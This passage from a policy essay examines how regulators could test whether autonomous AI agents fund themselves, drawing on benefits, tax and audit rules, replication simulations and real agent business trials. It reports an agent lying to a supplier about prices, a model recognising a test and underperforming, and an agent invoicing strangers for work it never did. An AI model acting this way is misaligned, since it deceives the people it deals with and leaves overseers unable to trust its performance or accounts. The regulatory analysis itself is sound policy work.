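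SSA is patient in other ways, because it wants people to try working without immediately risking their benefits. Under SSA's *§ 404.1574. Evaluation guides if you are an employee*, work that ends within six months because of the person's impairment can count as an unsuccessful attempt, which doesn't show that the person can support themselves. Someone already receiving benefits also has a trial period. According to SSA, they must work at least nine months, not necessarily consecutive, within a rolling 60 months before that work can show that the disability has ended. A regulator has less reason to be patient with agents, because it doesn't need to encourage stray agents to support themselves, and six months is enough time for four copies of the invented agent.

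The date from which the period runs can matter too. When auditors assess whether a company is a "going concern", meaning that it can stay in business, they look at the twelve months from the date of the accounts under the old rule. *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), starts the twelve months on the day the company approves the accounts, according to a circular from ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. If a company closes its books in December and approves them in April, the old rule leaves only eight months of the assessment period still to come. An agent test based on accounts that are several months old would have the same weakness, and it would be more serious because the agent may have copied itself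 in the meantime.

#### Margins that answer different questions

The EU's threshold of half of costs looks far too low for an agent. If the invented agent earned only $600 a month against costs of $1,200, it would need another $600 from a sponsor. But statisticians use the EU test to check whether a government-controlled body behaves like a business, selling at prices that affect what people buy. The European Commission's *General features and basic principles* explains that when such a body counts as a market corporation, its deficit and debt stay out of the government's figures. A body can meet this test and still lose money. A break-even test is meant to show whether the agent would survive, and an agent that covers 60% of its bills would not survive without savings.

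The EU's treatment of borderline cases is more useful. A small or exceptional shortfall need not move a body into the government sector, but one year below the line is enough if statisticians expect the next two to be below it as well. A new body has no history, so statisticians rely on a realistic business plan and revise the decision if the plan fails. A drafter could use the operator's forecast in the same way for an agent in its first month. An operator that had told investors its agent would be profitable by spring would find it hard to argue to a regulator that the agent could never be profitable.

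The disability test uses a fixed sum, which SSA's *What's New in 2026?* gives as $1,690 a month for people who are not blind. Someone who earns $50 a month is plainly below it, so SSA needn't argue about their exact earnings. A similar minimum for agents, say a surplus of $75 a month, would exempt any agent that needs more than a year to save $900 for a copy. Many agents near break-even would also no longer be classified mostly by luck.

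Like the microfinance lenders, SSA removes subsidies before it applies its limit. SSA's *DI 10510.012 Determining Countable Income* (2024) describes Mr. J., a disabled former mechanic who ran a candy counter in an office lobby in 2005 and made $925 a month, above that year's limit of $830. A janitor restocked his shelves for an hour a day without pay. SSA valued this help at the local wage of $7.25 an hour, or about $145 a month, and subtracted it from his income. That left $780, so Mr. J. was below the limit. The same method would apply directly to the deliveries that the creator's brother makes for an agent.

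#### Who benefits from passing

A result doesn't have to settle the matter. Under the hobby-loss rule in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, a taxpayer whose activity made a profit in three of the last five years is presumed to run it for profit, "unless the Secretary establishes to the contrary". The presumption helps the taxpayer to deduct losses from the activity in bad years. Failing the test proves nothing either way. eCFR's *§ 1.183-1 Activities not engaged in for profit*, the tax regulation on this rule, adds that no inference arises from a failure. (The regulation still prints an older test of two years in five, which the statute overrides.)

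A break-even test would work well as a rebuttable presumption. An agent that broke even over three months would come under the law unless its operator could show that a sponsor was covering its costs or that the result came from one unusual sale. An agent that failed the test could still come under the law if the regulator showed that it ran on stolen computing or had a large reserve.

The hobby-loss rule also lets a new taxpayer postpone the decision until the end of the fifth year, which would be far too generous for agents. Taxpayers want to pass the hobby-loss test, but operators trying to keep their agents below a threshold would want to fail it, and counting profitable periods makes that easy. Suppose the invented agent makes $1,500 over five months. If the operator can arrange for the accounts to show a $900 profit in each of two months and a $100 loss in each of the other three, the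 agent will have the same total surplus but will have been profitable in only two months out of five.

Even without manipulation, counting profitable months is a little less accurate than adding up the money. The invented agent with the $900 spread would fail a test requiring at least three profitable months out of five about 27% of the time, but it would lose money over the five months as a whole only 23% of the time. Counting protects against a single windfall, which might be why a tax authority likes it. For agents, adding up the surplus and dealing with unusual windfalls separately seems better.

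The disability test creates incentives closer to those of an agent test, because someone who wants benefits has a reason to show low earnings. SSA normally accepts low average earnings as evidence that a person isn't doing substantial work. It may look at other evidence if the person can control when or how much an employer pays them, for instance when a relative owns the company. Agent operators often control when their agents send invoices and pay bills, so a regulator will probably need other evidence quite often.

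Company auditors have to watch for bias too. IAASB (2025) requires them to evaluate the method, assumptions and data behind management's going-concern assessment, whether or not anything looks wrong. An IAASB fact sheet adds that they must test whether management intends to carry out its plans and can do so. Managers usually want their company to look healthy, while an agent's operator might make overly pessimistic forecasts every quarter, so the auditor would use a similar method to check for undue pessimism.

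The more important difference is that the going-concern assessment, unlike the other three tests, is about the future. A company that has lost money for years can still be a going concern if it has enough cash to pay its bills.

### A server fleet that plans by runway

Each node in EternalSeedBox, the fleet of video-sharing servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse built, bases every decision on its runway, meaning how long its money will last. This makes the simulations of the fleet useful for studying the effect of savings. They are not evidence of what an AI agent could think of by itself, because no language model makes the decisions.

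At each twelve-hour check, a node with between two and 30 days of rent left buys enough credit for another 30 before it considers whether it can afford a child. To decide, it adds up its prepaid days, its credit with the hosting company and its Bitcoin, and converts the total into days of rent at €3.27 each. A child starts with 30 days of rent, plus its 40% share of the money that the parent can pass on. By Dogariu and Pouwelse's calculation, ignoring small fees, a parent with a runway of $R$ days is left with

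$$R' = R - 30 - 0.4(R - 60) = 0.6R - 6.$$

With the default settings, $R'$ must be at least 90 days, so $R$ must be at least 160 days. A node with 160 days creates a child with 70 days and keeps 90. A node with 500 days can create three children in succession, ending with about 96 days, and then has to stop.

In the run with €10,000 and no income, the first of the 33 nodes expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Copying added nothing to the fleet's combined life of 3,061 node-days, and the same money could have kept one server running for more than eight years. Spreading it over 33 servers made the fleet's life much shorter, but anyone trying to stop it in that time would have had to find 33 machines. The fleet also reached its full size in less than a month, too fast for even the shortest test period in the first table to detect.

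Dogariu and Pouwelse's second run, with its generous simulated income, shows a different problem with choosing a period. It lasted 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The host computer could not handle many more than 60 nodes, so they cut off all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the number fell to 40. The population fluctuated between about 40 and 80 until the computer crashed.

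If an auditor's test period had fallen inside one of these pauses, the fleet would have shown no revenue while dozens of nodes kept running on savings. A longer period would have included times when the fleet was earning and given the opposite result. The cycle came from the limits of one computer, but seasonal demand could produce the same pattern. A tax-preparation agent might earn most of its money in spring and run on it until the following year.

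The second run also allowed the copying rule to evolve. Each node has an inherited "caution" value $c$, which changes slightly from parent to child, and it must keep $60(1+c)$ days of runway after copying, or between 81 and 114 days across the permitted values. While income was flowing, nodes with low caution reproduced about 50% faster than nodes with high caution. The researchers expected cautious nodes to survive the pauses better, but they died faster, at 0.0088 deaths per node-day against 0.0066 for nodes with low caution.

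This suggests that natural selection could favour lineages with small reserves when money is easy to get, which would make the fastest-spreading lineages look poorer. The evidence is weak, though. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the pauses were too short to harm careless nodes, and the most cautious third of the range also became more common over the run, as did the least cautious.

### Runway as a second way to pass

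Savings also matter to profitable agents. Suppose the invented agent with the $900 monthly spread never copies itself, keeps every surplus and settles its bills once a month. If it starts with $1,200, it has about a 28% chance of running out of money at some point, even though its profit averages $300 a month. If it starts with $3,600, the chance is about 5%. That $3,600 covers three months of costs, which is close to the 90 days that a default EternalSeedBox node keeps in reserve.

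A reserve slows growth, however. If the invented agent had to keep 90 days of costs in reserve after copying itself, it would need to save $4,500 before its first copy instead of $900. At $300 a month, that would take 15 months instead of three. So a large reserve makes an agent harder to stop by cutting off its income, but it can also be a sign that the agent spreads cautiously.

Replacing the break-even test with a runway test would be a mistake, because a lineage that spent every dollar on copies would have almost no runway while it was growing as fast as it could. Runway is still attractive to a drafter because it avoids having to choose a past period. An auditor can read a balance on any day, without waiting months for luck to average out.

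A combined test could ask whether the agent can pay its bills for the next twelve months from its savings and its expected surplus:

$$S + 12(R - K) \geq 0.$$

Here $S$ is the agent's savings, and $R$ and $K$ are its average monthly revenue and running costs. The formula is roughly the going-concern question in mathematical form. The table applies it to four versions of the invented agent, each with running costs of $1,200 a month.

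| Version | Monthly surplus | Savings | Break-even | Runway with no income | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on copies | $300 | $0 | Passes | None | Passes by $3,600 |
| Lives on a donation | −$1,200 | $32,100 | Fails | About 27 months | Passes by $17,700 |
| Loses a little, with a reserve | −$300 | $5,000 | Fails | About 4 months | Passes by $1,400 |
| Loses a little, with almost no reserve | −$300 | $900 | Fails | About 3 weeks | Fails by $2,700 |

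The combined test catches the first three agents, which could all keep running for a year after their sponsor left, but not the last, which would need help. Twelve months is a policy choice, and a shorter period would catch more agents that are running on savings. The period should at least be longer than the authorities need to find an agent and shut it down.

The formula goes wrong once an agent has spread. After the donor-funded agent buys nine copies, it has $24,000 left and ten agents to run, at a total of $12,000 a month. It now fails the combined test by $120,000, so it has escaped the law by replicating, which the law was meant to prevent. EternalSeedBox would escape a twelve-month rule in the same way, since its 33 nodes lasted only about 93 days each on average.

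The test should ask whether the lineage could keep at least one copy running for twelve months, because a single surviving copy can restart the lineage if money arrives later. This would cost the donor-funded lineage $14,400, well within its $24,000. One EternalSeedBox node costs €1,176 a year, so the fleet would have met this condition from its first day until nearly all the money was gone.

Savings should count only if the agent can spend them without its sponsor. The complaint-answering company might prepay a year of computing for its agents, but it could cancel the contract or switch the agents off at any time. A developer who can empty the shared wallet has similar control. If the combined test counted that money, it would cover thousands of ordinary business agents whose owners had paid their bills in advance.

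The value of the savings can also change quickly. Dogariu and Pouwelse fixed the price of Bitcoin at €50,000 in their simulation. If the price halved, a node with 30 prepaid days and 130 days' worth of Bitcoin would drop from 160 days of runway to 95 and could no longer create a child. A drafter could use an average price over several weeks, or count only part of the value of volatile assets. Prepaid hosting does not have this problem, but it is worth little if the hosting company closes the account.

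## Obtaining the records and dealing with evasion

In the invented example so far, the auditor already had the agent's accounts. A real auditor would have to collect them from several companies, most of which know nothing about each other's dealings with the agent.

| Figure | Dollars per month | Who holds the record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,500 | Payment processor, exchange or public blockchain | Whether the buyers are the creator's friends |
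| Inference, including retries | 900 | Model provider | What the agent earned with it |
| Hosting | 100 | Cloud host | What the server was doing |
| Tools and accounts | 150 | Several small sellers | The other sellers' bills |
| Payment fees | 50 | Payment processor | Money that arrived another way |
| Gifts, free help, borrowed machines | Unknown | Operator | Possibly everything, if nobody wrote it down |

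*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how computing providers could help regulators, notes that these companies already collect customers' card, bank and tax details for billing. They also measure how heavily customers use the machines, but by design they typically can't inspect what is running there. The invented agent's host could therefore confirm that somebody paid $100 for a server, but not that an agent was using it or had any customers. The model provider can count tokens exactly, but if an operator runs ten agents through one account, the bill combines the usage of all ten.

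Records from a bank account or wallet that handles all the agent's money come closest to showing both its income and its expenses. They still omit any bills that someone else pays, and those bills determine whether the agent has a sponsor.

### Joining the records

An auditor can reconcile the records as in an ordinary audit. The operator lists the agent's accounts, and the auditor asks each company for a statement and compares the payments with the invoices. If the invented agent's wallet paid out $1,200 but the invoices total $900, the agent probably bought $300 of something from a supplier missing from the list. If the invoices total $1,200 but the wallet paid only $300, someone else paid the other $900.

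This works for one agent at a time, and only after the authority knows the agent exists. A shared identifier would make the search quicker. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. If an agent gave the same identifier to its model provider, its host and its payment company, an authority could ask each of them for all records filed under it.

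*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that such a scheme must require agents to present credentials from a registry when they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and health care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) predicts that market pressure will help, because each organisation that admits only registered agents gives other organisations a reason to register theirs.

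Experience with a voluntary registry is discouraging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, and counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains in the first three and a half months. Most were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. A compulsory registry with checks might do better, but a stray agent would be among the last to register.

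Reporting duties wouldn't need the agent's cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers log usage under verified identities, report suspicious activity and open their records to inspectors. But that proposal is about training frontier models, and its identity checks apply only to customers who exceed a computing threshold. A threshold low enough to include the hypothetical agent, which rents a $100 server, would also include many personal websites and student projects, so most reports would concern people who have no agent. A power to audit particular agents on suspicion seems more proportionate, although it would miss agents that nobody had complained about.

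### What machine-payment records show

Cards are a poor way for agents to pay each other small sums. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) quotes a standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for the processor Stripe. At that rate, a seller would keep about a tenth of a cent from a 31-cent sale. The most widely used alternative is x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins. When an agent requests something from a website, such as a weather forecast, the site replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount. A third party, called the facilitator, then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

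Anyone can look up on the ledger which address paid which, when and how much. But the ledger doesn't record what the agent sold or who controls either address, so an auditor can't determine the agent's revenue from it alone.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, such as wallets with the same source of funds. Only 15% reached anyone outside an identified group.

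In one of these groups, someone put $10,000 into a funding wallet and used it to supply 337 other wallets, which made 31.6 million payments into a single hub. The hub received about $416,000 and sent 98% of it back to the funding wallet. An auditor who looked only at the hub would have recorded the full $416,000 as revenue. Faking sales like this costs the seller almost nothing, because the facilitators pay the fees.

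The same pattern can be innocent. Some companies hold wallets for many customers' agents and fund them all from one treasury, so a common source of money doesn't prove that one person controls them all. Ling and colleagues leave open whether the 64% involved real customers. They can say only that independent commerce was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments to services in a public catalogue from outside any identified group, and the upper figure counts everything they could not show to be fictitious. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), which looked at a single x402 implementation, found that one month's dollar volume came from circular transfers and another's from calls costing less than a cent each.

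Few sellers earned enough for the distinction to affect a break-even test. The hypothetical agent needs $1,200 a month, whereas Ling and colleagues found median lifetime revenue of $3.96 among the 624 catalogue sellers that had ever received a payment. Only 97 of those sellers had taken in $100 or more.

Even a genuine payment may be hard to assign to a particular agent. Several agents can share a wallet, and some marketplaces hold the buyer's money in a common account until the work is done. Xiong and colleagues looked up the x402 payments cited in 669 customer reviews on Base and found that 668 of the payments had gone into the same shared account. That account later pays sellers at other addresses, none of which matched a registered agent's wallet. A payment can be clearly assigned to an agent only when it goes directly to a wallet declared by that agent alone.

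AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, produces much better evidence about each purchase. Google announced it in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. A user signs a "mandate" that sets limits, such as a budget, and the agent later signs a second one for a specific purchase within those limits. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the buyer's agent and the merchant can supply the mandate and receipt for the goods. The agent, the payment network and the payment companies can supply the mandate and receipt for the payment.

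These records would help an auditor identify a sponsor, because the first mandate can normally be traced to the person whose money the agent is spending. They would be less useful for a stray agent, because an agent spending its own earnings may have no user to sign for it. The specification leaves open how long companies must keep the records and how anyone would retrieve them, so a statute would have to settle both.

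### From a company's books to stolen hardware

The complaint-answering company is the easiest case. It has invoices, bank statements and an accountant, and it clearly pays for its agents. An auditor would mainly have to separate the agents' bills from the company's other expenses, which would be simpler if the law required a separate ledger for each lineage.

A hobbyist with one wallet is only a little harder to assess. Suppose the agent earns $1,000 a month into the wallet and pays $300 from it for hosting, tools and fees, while the hobbyist pays the $900 inference bill with a personal card. The wallet shows a $700 surplus, but the agent loses $200 a month. One card statement would correct the mistake, if the hobbyist kept it.

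An agent could also pay in cryptocurrency for hosting sold without identity checks. Xu imagines markets in which agents bid for computing from their own wallets and smart contracts allocate it and process the payments. There might be no invoice in anyone's name, but an auditor could still work backwards from the change in the agent's balance.

Suppose the wallet holds $2,000 at the start of January and $2,900 at the end of March, the agent has run throughout, and no gifts have arrived. The agent has therefore earned $900 more than it spent, and the auditor doesn't need to know what any single payment was for. The method fails if a sponsor pays some of the agent's bills from another account, or if a gift arrives from a wallet that nobody has connected to the sponsor. Money the agent moves to a second wallet also looks like spending unless the auditor finds that wallet.

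The hardest case is an agent that runs a downloadable model on its operator's own machine or on stolen computing, because it has no invoices for inference or hosting. At the operator's home, the only trace may be a share of the electricity bill. If the computing is stolen, the victims hold the records, and each notices at most a slow machine or a slightly higher bill. Even with imputed costs, accounts help little because the auditor doesn't know how much computing the agent used, so investigators would have to find and examine the machines. This is another reason not to require a surplus calculation before covering an agent that runs on stolen computing.

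### Keeping an agent under the line

An operator who wanted to avoid the legal duties could erase the hypothetical agent's surplus of $300 a month, or $900 a quarter, in several ways.

| What the operator does | What the accounts show | What the statute could say |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $310 of needless inference a month | A loss of $10 a month | Count only what the agent needs to keep going |
| Divides the sales and bills among five agents | Five surpluses of $60, each below a $75 minimum | Add together agents under common control |
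| Delays $1,000 of March's receipts until April | A loss of $100 for the quarter | Count income when the agent does the work |
| Gets a friend to pay a $20 phone bill | An agent with a sponsor | Ask whether the agent could pay the bill itself |

Deliberate waste can be hard to tell from caution or incompetence. An agent that does every job three times may be wasting money on purpose, or it may be checking its work. A jump in spending just before a test is suspicious, and so is a large fee to a company the operator owns.

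Delayed income is easier to catch because the amount delayed has to grow each quarter. To show the same $100 loss every quarter, the operator would have to hold back $2,000 of income at the end of June, $3,000 at the end of September and $4,000 at the end of December. By then, customers would owe the agent almost three months of sales.

Splitting calls for an aggregation rule, and financial regulation provides a model. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a rule proposed by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and other agencies, notes that money services businesses must already verify and record a customer's identity for cash transactions above $10,000, "individually or in aggregate". A customer therefore can't avoid the check by splitting $12,000 into two payments of $6,000.

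For agents, the difficulty is proving that the same person controls them. A common source of funds should create a presumption of common control, which a company holding wallets for unrelated customers could rebut by showing its customer list. Money that returns to the funder is stronger evidence. The authority should decide which agents' accounts to combine, because an operator would choose a combination in which some agents' losses hide another's profit.

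A token sponsor may not defeat the law's purpose. If the friend who pays the phone bill also accepts responsibility for the agent and can switch it off, the authority has the accountable person it wanted. The arrangement does harm when the friend has no money or no control over the agent. The law could therefore recognise a sponsor only if that person either pays for something the agent could not afford alone, or accepts legal responsibility for its liabilities and has a working means of stopping it.

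Some operators will instead exaggerate how far an agent funds itself. A developer selling a token on the strength of an agent's independence would want the agent to meet the threshold, and could send money round a loop like the one Ling and colleagues traced. Excluding payments from linked wallets deals with this too.

No statute can list every way to evade the threshold, so an agent statute could include a general anti-avoidance rule. Many countries have such a rule in their tax laws, which lets the authority disregard an arrangement made mainly to avoid tax. The rule would make the law less predictable, so it should apply only to arrangements with no other plausible purpose. A hobbyist who closes an agent's savings account to spend the money should not have to defend the decision.

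### Who has to prove what

The operator usually knows far more about the agent's finances than the authority could discover, which is a good reason to make the authority prove only a few visible facts. The authority might have to show that the agent ran for three months, took money from outsiders and paid at least some of its own bills. The law would then presume that the agent had broken even unless the operator showed otherwise. The hobbyist could rebut the presumption with the card statement for $900 of inference.

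Such a presumption also removes the incentive to lose records. But it is only fair if operators know in advance which records to keep and for how long. If the law uses a 12-month test and an audit takes three months, operators would need to keep those records for at least 15 months.

The burden of proof would fall most heavily on hobbyists, who keep the worst records, while a company with an accountant could meet it easily. One remedy is to let anyone who registers as responsible for an agent skip the financial questions. Operators would then need to produce financial records only to argue that the duty did not apply. Shifting the burden of proof achieves little when an agent has no known operator, because nobody is there to answer. The authority has to act against the agent's money and accounts instead.

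### What an authority can do about a finding

A fine deters an operator whom the authority can identify and who has something to lose. Qu and colleagues argue that legal liability depends on an owner who remains identifiable and accountable, which a stray agent may not have. They also doubt that fines will deter people who release agents out of ideology, malice or curiosity, especially when releasing one costs little.

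Ordering companies to close the agent's accounts doesn't require an owner. One order to the host would be enough to stop a single agent. Stopping the invented lineage could take orders to hosts in several countries, and those orders would together have to remove more than a third of the copies each month. An order to the model provider wouldn't stop any copy that ran a downloadable model.

Freezing the agent's funds is the remedy that has changed most recently. No company can disable a cryptographic wallet, but a stablecoin's issuer can usually block the coins inside it. In the United States, the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that under the proposed rules, issuers would need the technical means to seize, freeze or destroy their coins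 when lawfully ordered to. The requirement would extend to the secondary market, which Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes as activity in which the issuer takes part only through a smart contract. Payments between agents would ordinarily be secondary-market activity.

The issuer would not have to find the agent, however. The law firm Sidley notes that issuers would have no duty to monitor secondary-market transfers or report suspicious ones. They would have to check only their direct customers' identities, because the agencies provisionally judged a wider duty unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). According to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements*, an issuer would have to act only if someone could identify the coins or the wallet with "reasonable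 particularity". The authority would therefore have to supply the wallet address.

Parts of this framework are unfinished. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the US banking regulator completed its main rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to separate rules. A month earlier, lawmakers asked Circle, the issuer of USDC, what identity controls are needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

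If an issuer froze the invented agent's wallet just before the agent bought its first copy, the agent would lose $900 and about three months of growth. It could then create another wallet for free and send customers the new address, which would preserve most of its income. If it had prepaid its hosting, it might not stop for even a day. Savings kept in Bitcoin would be harder to freeze, because Bitcoin has no issuer.

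A freeze can also hit the wrong people, such as the customers of a company that holds their money in the frozen wallet. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN and OFAC on PPSI AML/CFT and Sanctions Program Requirements* asks for lawful process and procedural safeguards before any secondary-market freeze that affects people in the US. That seems right for a finding that may rest on a presumption and three months of lucky earnings. A short emergency freeze, with a hearing soon afterwards, would be a reasonable compromise when the agent is about to move its money.

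Qu and colleagues also suggest measures that don't depend on a finding against a specific agent, such as making fully automated participation more expensive or requiring proof that a human is present in sensitive settings. They don't expect these measures to eliminate self-funding agents. In their view, central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay its own costs.

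This is probably true, but the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the amount of fraud and spam from stray agents depends on how many there are, so reducing their number is worthwhile. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few such systems could do disproportionate damage, as early botnets did. Enforcement would also remove the agents with known owners and ordinary hosting first, so those that remained would increasingly be the ones whose financial records nobody can obtain.

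## Applying the test to agents with published accounts

Several operators have published figures for real agents, although most leave out at least one large cost. Applying the break-even test in two ways shows how much these omissions matter. The broad reading counts all the money an agent receives as revenue, and only the bills in the agent's own accounts as costs. The narrow reading counts only sales to strangers as revenue, and adds to the costs the market price of everything a sponsor supplies, including any human help the agent needs. An agent that passes only on the broad reading may be relying on subsidies from its owner.

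### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat system. According to Anthropic, it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, let customers talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop lost money even before counting the cost of inference, so it fails the test on both readings.

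Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere that summer. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

The second phase of the project is harder to judge. Claudius got newer models, customer-tracking software and a procedure that required it to research each price before quoting it. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. On the broad reading, Claudius passes the test in most of the later weeks.

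On the narrow reading, Claudius had almost no revenue, because nearly all the customers worked for the sponsor. It also depended on people to deliver the goods, stock the shelves and help it after customers had tricked it. If stocking the shelves took three hours a week at $40 an hour (both invented figures), the shop would need another $120 of weekly profit to pay for it. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make every purchase.

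Anthropic doesn't report how much it spent on inference, which may have been a substantial cost. It had added a second agent to act as Claudius's chief executive, and the two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". A break-even test would count the tokens used for those messages as running costs, even though the messages produced no sales.

### A café and a store with human staff

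Andon Labs has since opened two businesses to the public. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. These early figures don't settle whether Mona would pass a break-even test, because they include setup costs, which the test would leave out.

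The November figures are more useful. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. The café also has to pay for coffee and wages. An auditor doesn't need a complete ledger here, because every missing cost would make the loss larger.

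The other business is Andon Market in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent called Luna manages human clerks. Its founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

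That is a fall of $40,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month, though some of it presumably went on set-up costs. At the same rate, the remaining money would last seven and a half months. The store would therefore be $36,000 short over the next twelve months and would fail even the combined test, which counts savings.

People could also dispute how much of the store's business is Luna's. One clerk told a reporter that "It's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. An auditor can still count all the sales as Luna's revenue if they also count the clerks' wages as a cost.

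### Large profits in a simulation

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives the model $500 and charges $2 a day for the machine's location. The model finds suppliers by email. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model's score is the money in its account at the end.

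Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the real price of inference for some models, which makes a break-even calculation possible.

| Model | Final balance | Gain over the starting $500 | Real inference bill | Gain minus that bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 | $104 | $13,824 |
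| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 | $476 | $8,259 |

GPT-6 Sol's surplus is about $1,150 a month, nearly four times the invented agent's. The last column may understate the surplus. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists a simulated charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the model's balance already reflects this charge, subtracting the real bill counts inference twice.

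Only the inference bill in the simulation is real money. Equations determine what the simulated customers buy, based on price, weather, season and day of the week, and the machine is in a place where customers reliably turn up. Under a narrow reading of the test, GPT-6 Sol has no revenue and a loss of $104. The simulation tests a useful ability, managing a business that already has demand, but many of the real trials failed because hardly anyone bought anything.

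Competition also lowers the scores. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell from $14,428 to $10,530. Some of the profit comes from deception, though an auditor would still count it. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

The best models still earn far less than a skilled person could in the same simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's final balance.

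An agent can also score below its ability. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending-machine test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese news report. The model recognised the test and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A few weeks later, the same model made nearly all the sales in a trial with real customers.

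### Real businesses with three days to earn

In that trial, MMM-Bench (Make Me a Million-Bench), Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to potential customers. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

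新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that 15 AI-run businesses made 12 sales worth $698 and that all 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses for each business that total $2,742, which implies costs of about $3,440. The businesses fail the test on both readings, whether or not those costs include inference.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
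|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won because it spent the least. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, although Andon Labs thought this was based more on pessimism than on data. A break-even test has the same weakness as this ranking, because it can favor an agent that spends little over one that sells more. Exhibit Volume, which sold nothing and lost $18, came closer to passing than Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, even though finding customers is probably the harder part of becoming self-funding.

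Seventy-seven hours is too short a time to judge a new business, since some of the spending may pay off later. But if the losses had continued at the same rate, the average business would have used up its $1,000 about 18 days after opening.

Bottleneck Labs ran a similar trial with fewer restrictions and reported inference spending more clearly. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each given $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing and had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on everything else.

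Leaving out inference would reduce the average loss per agent from about $450 to about $50. Inference cost each agent about $133 a day, or $4,000 a month at that rate, even though almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. The comparable monthly figure for the invented agent is $900, including retries.

One agent, running Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Fake invoices across the trial totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided them all. Because nobody had paid and there was no work to pay for, the seven agents had no income and together lost about $3,160. An auditor who counted invoices as income would have found a surplus of more than $9,000.

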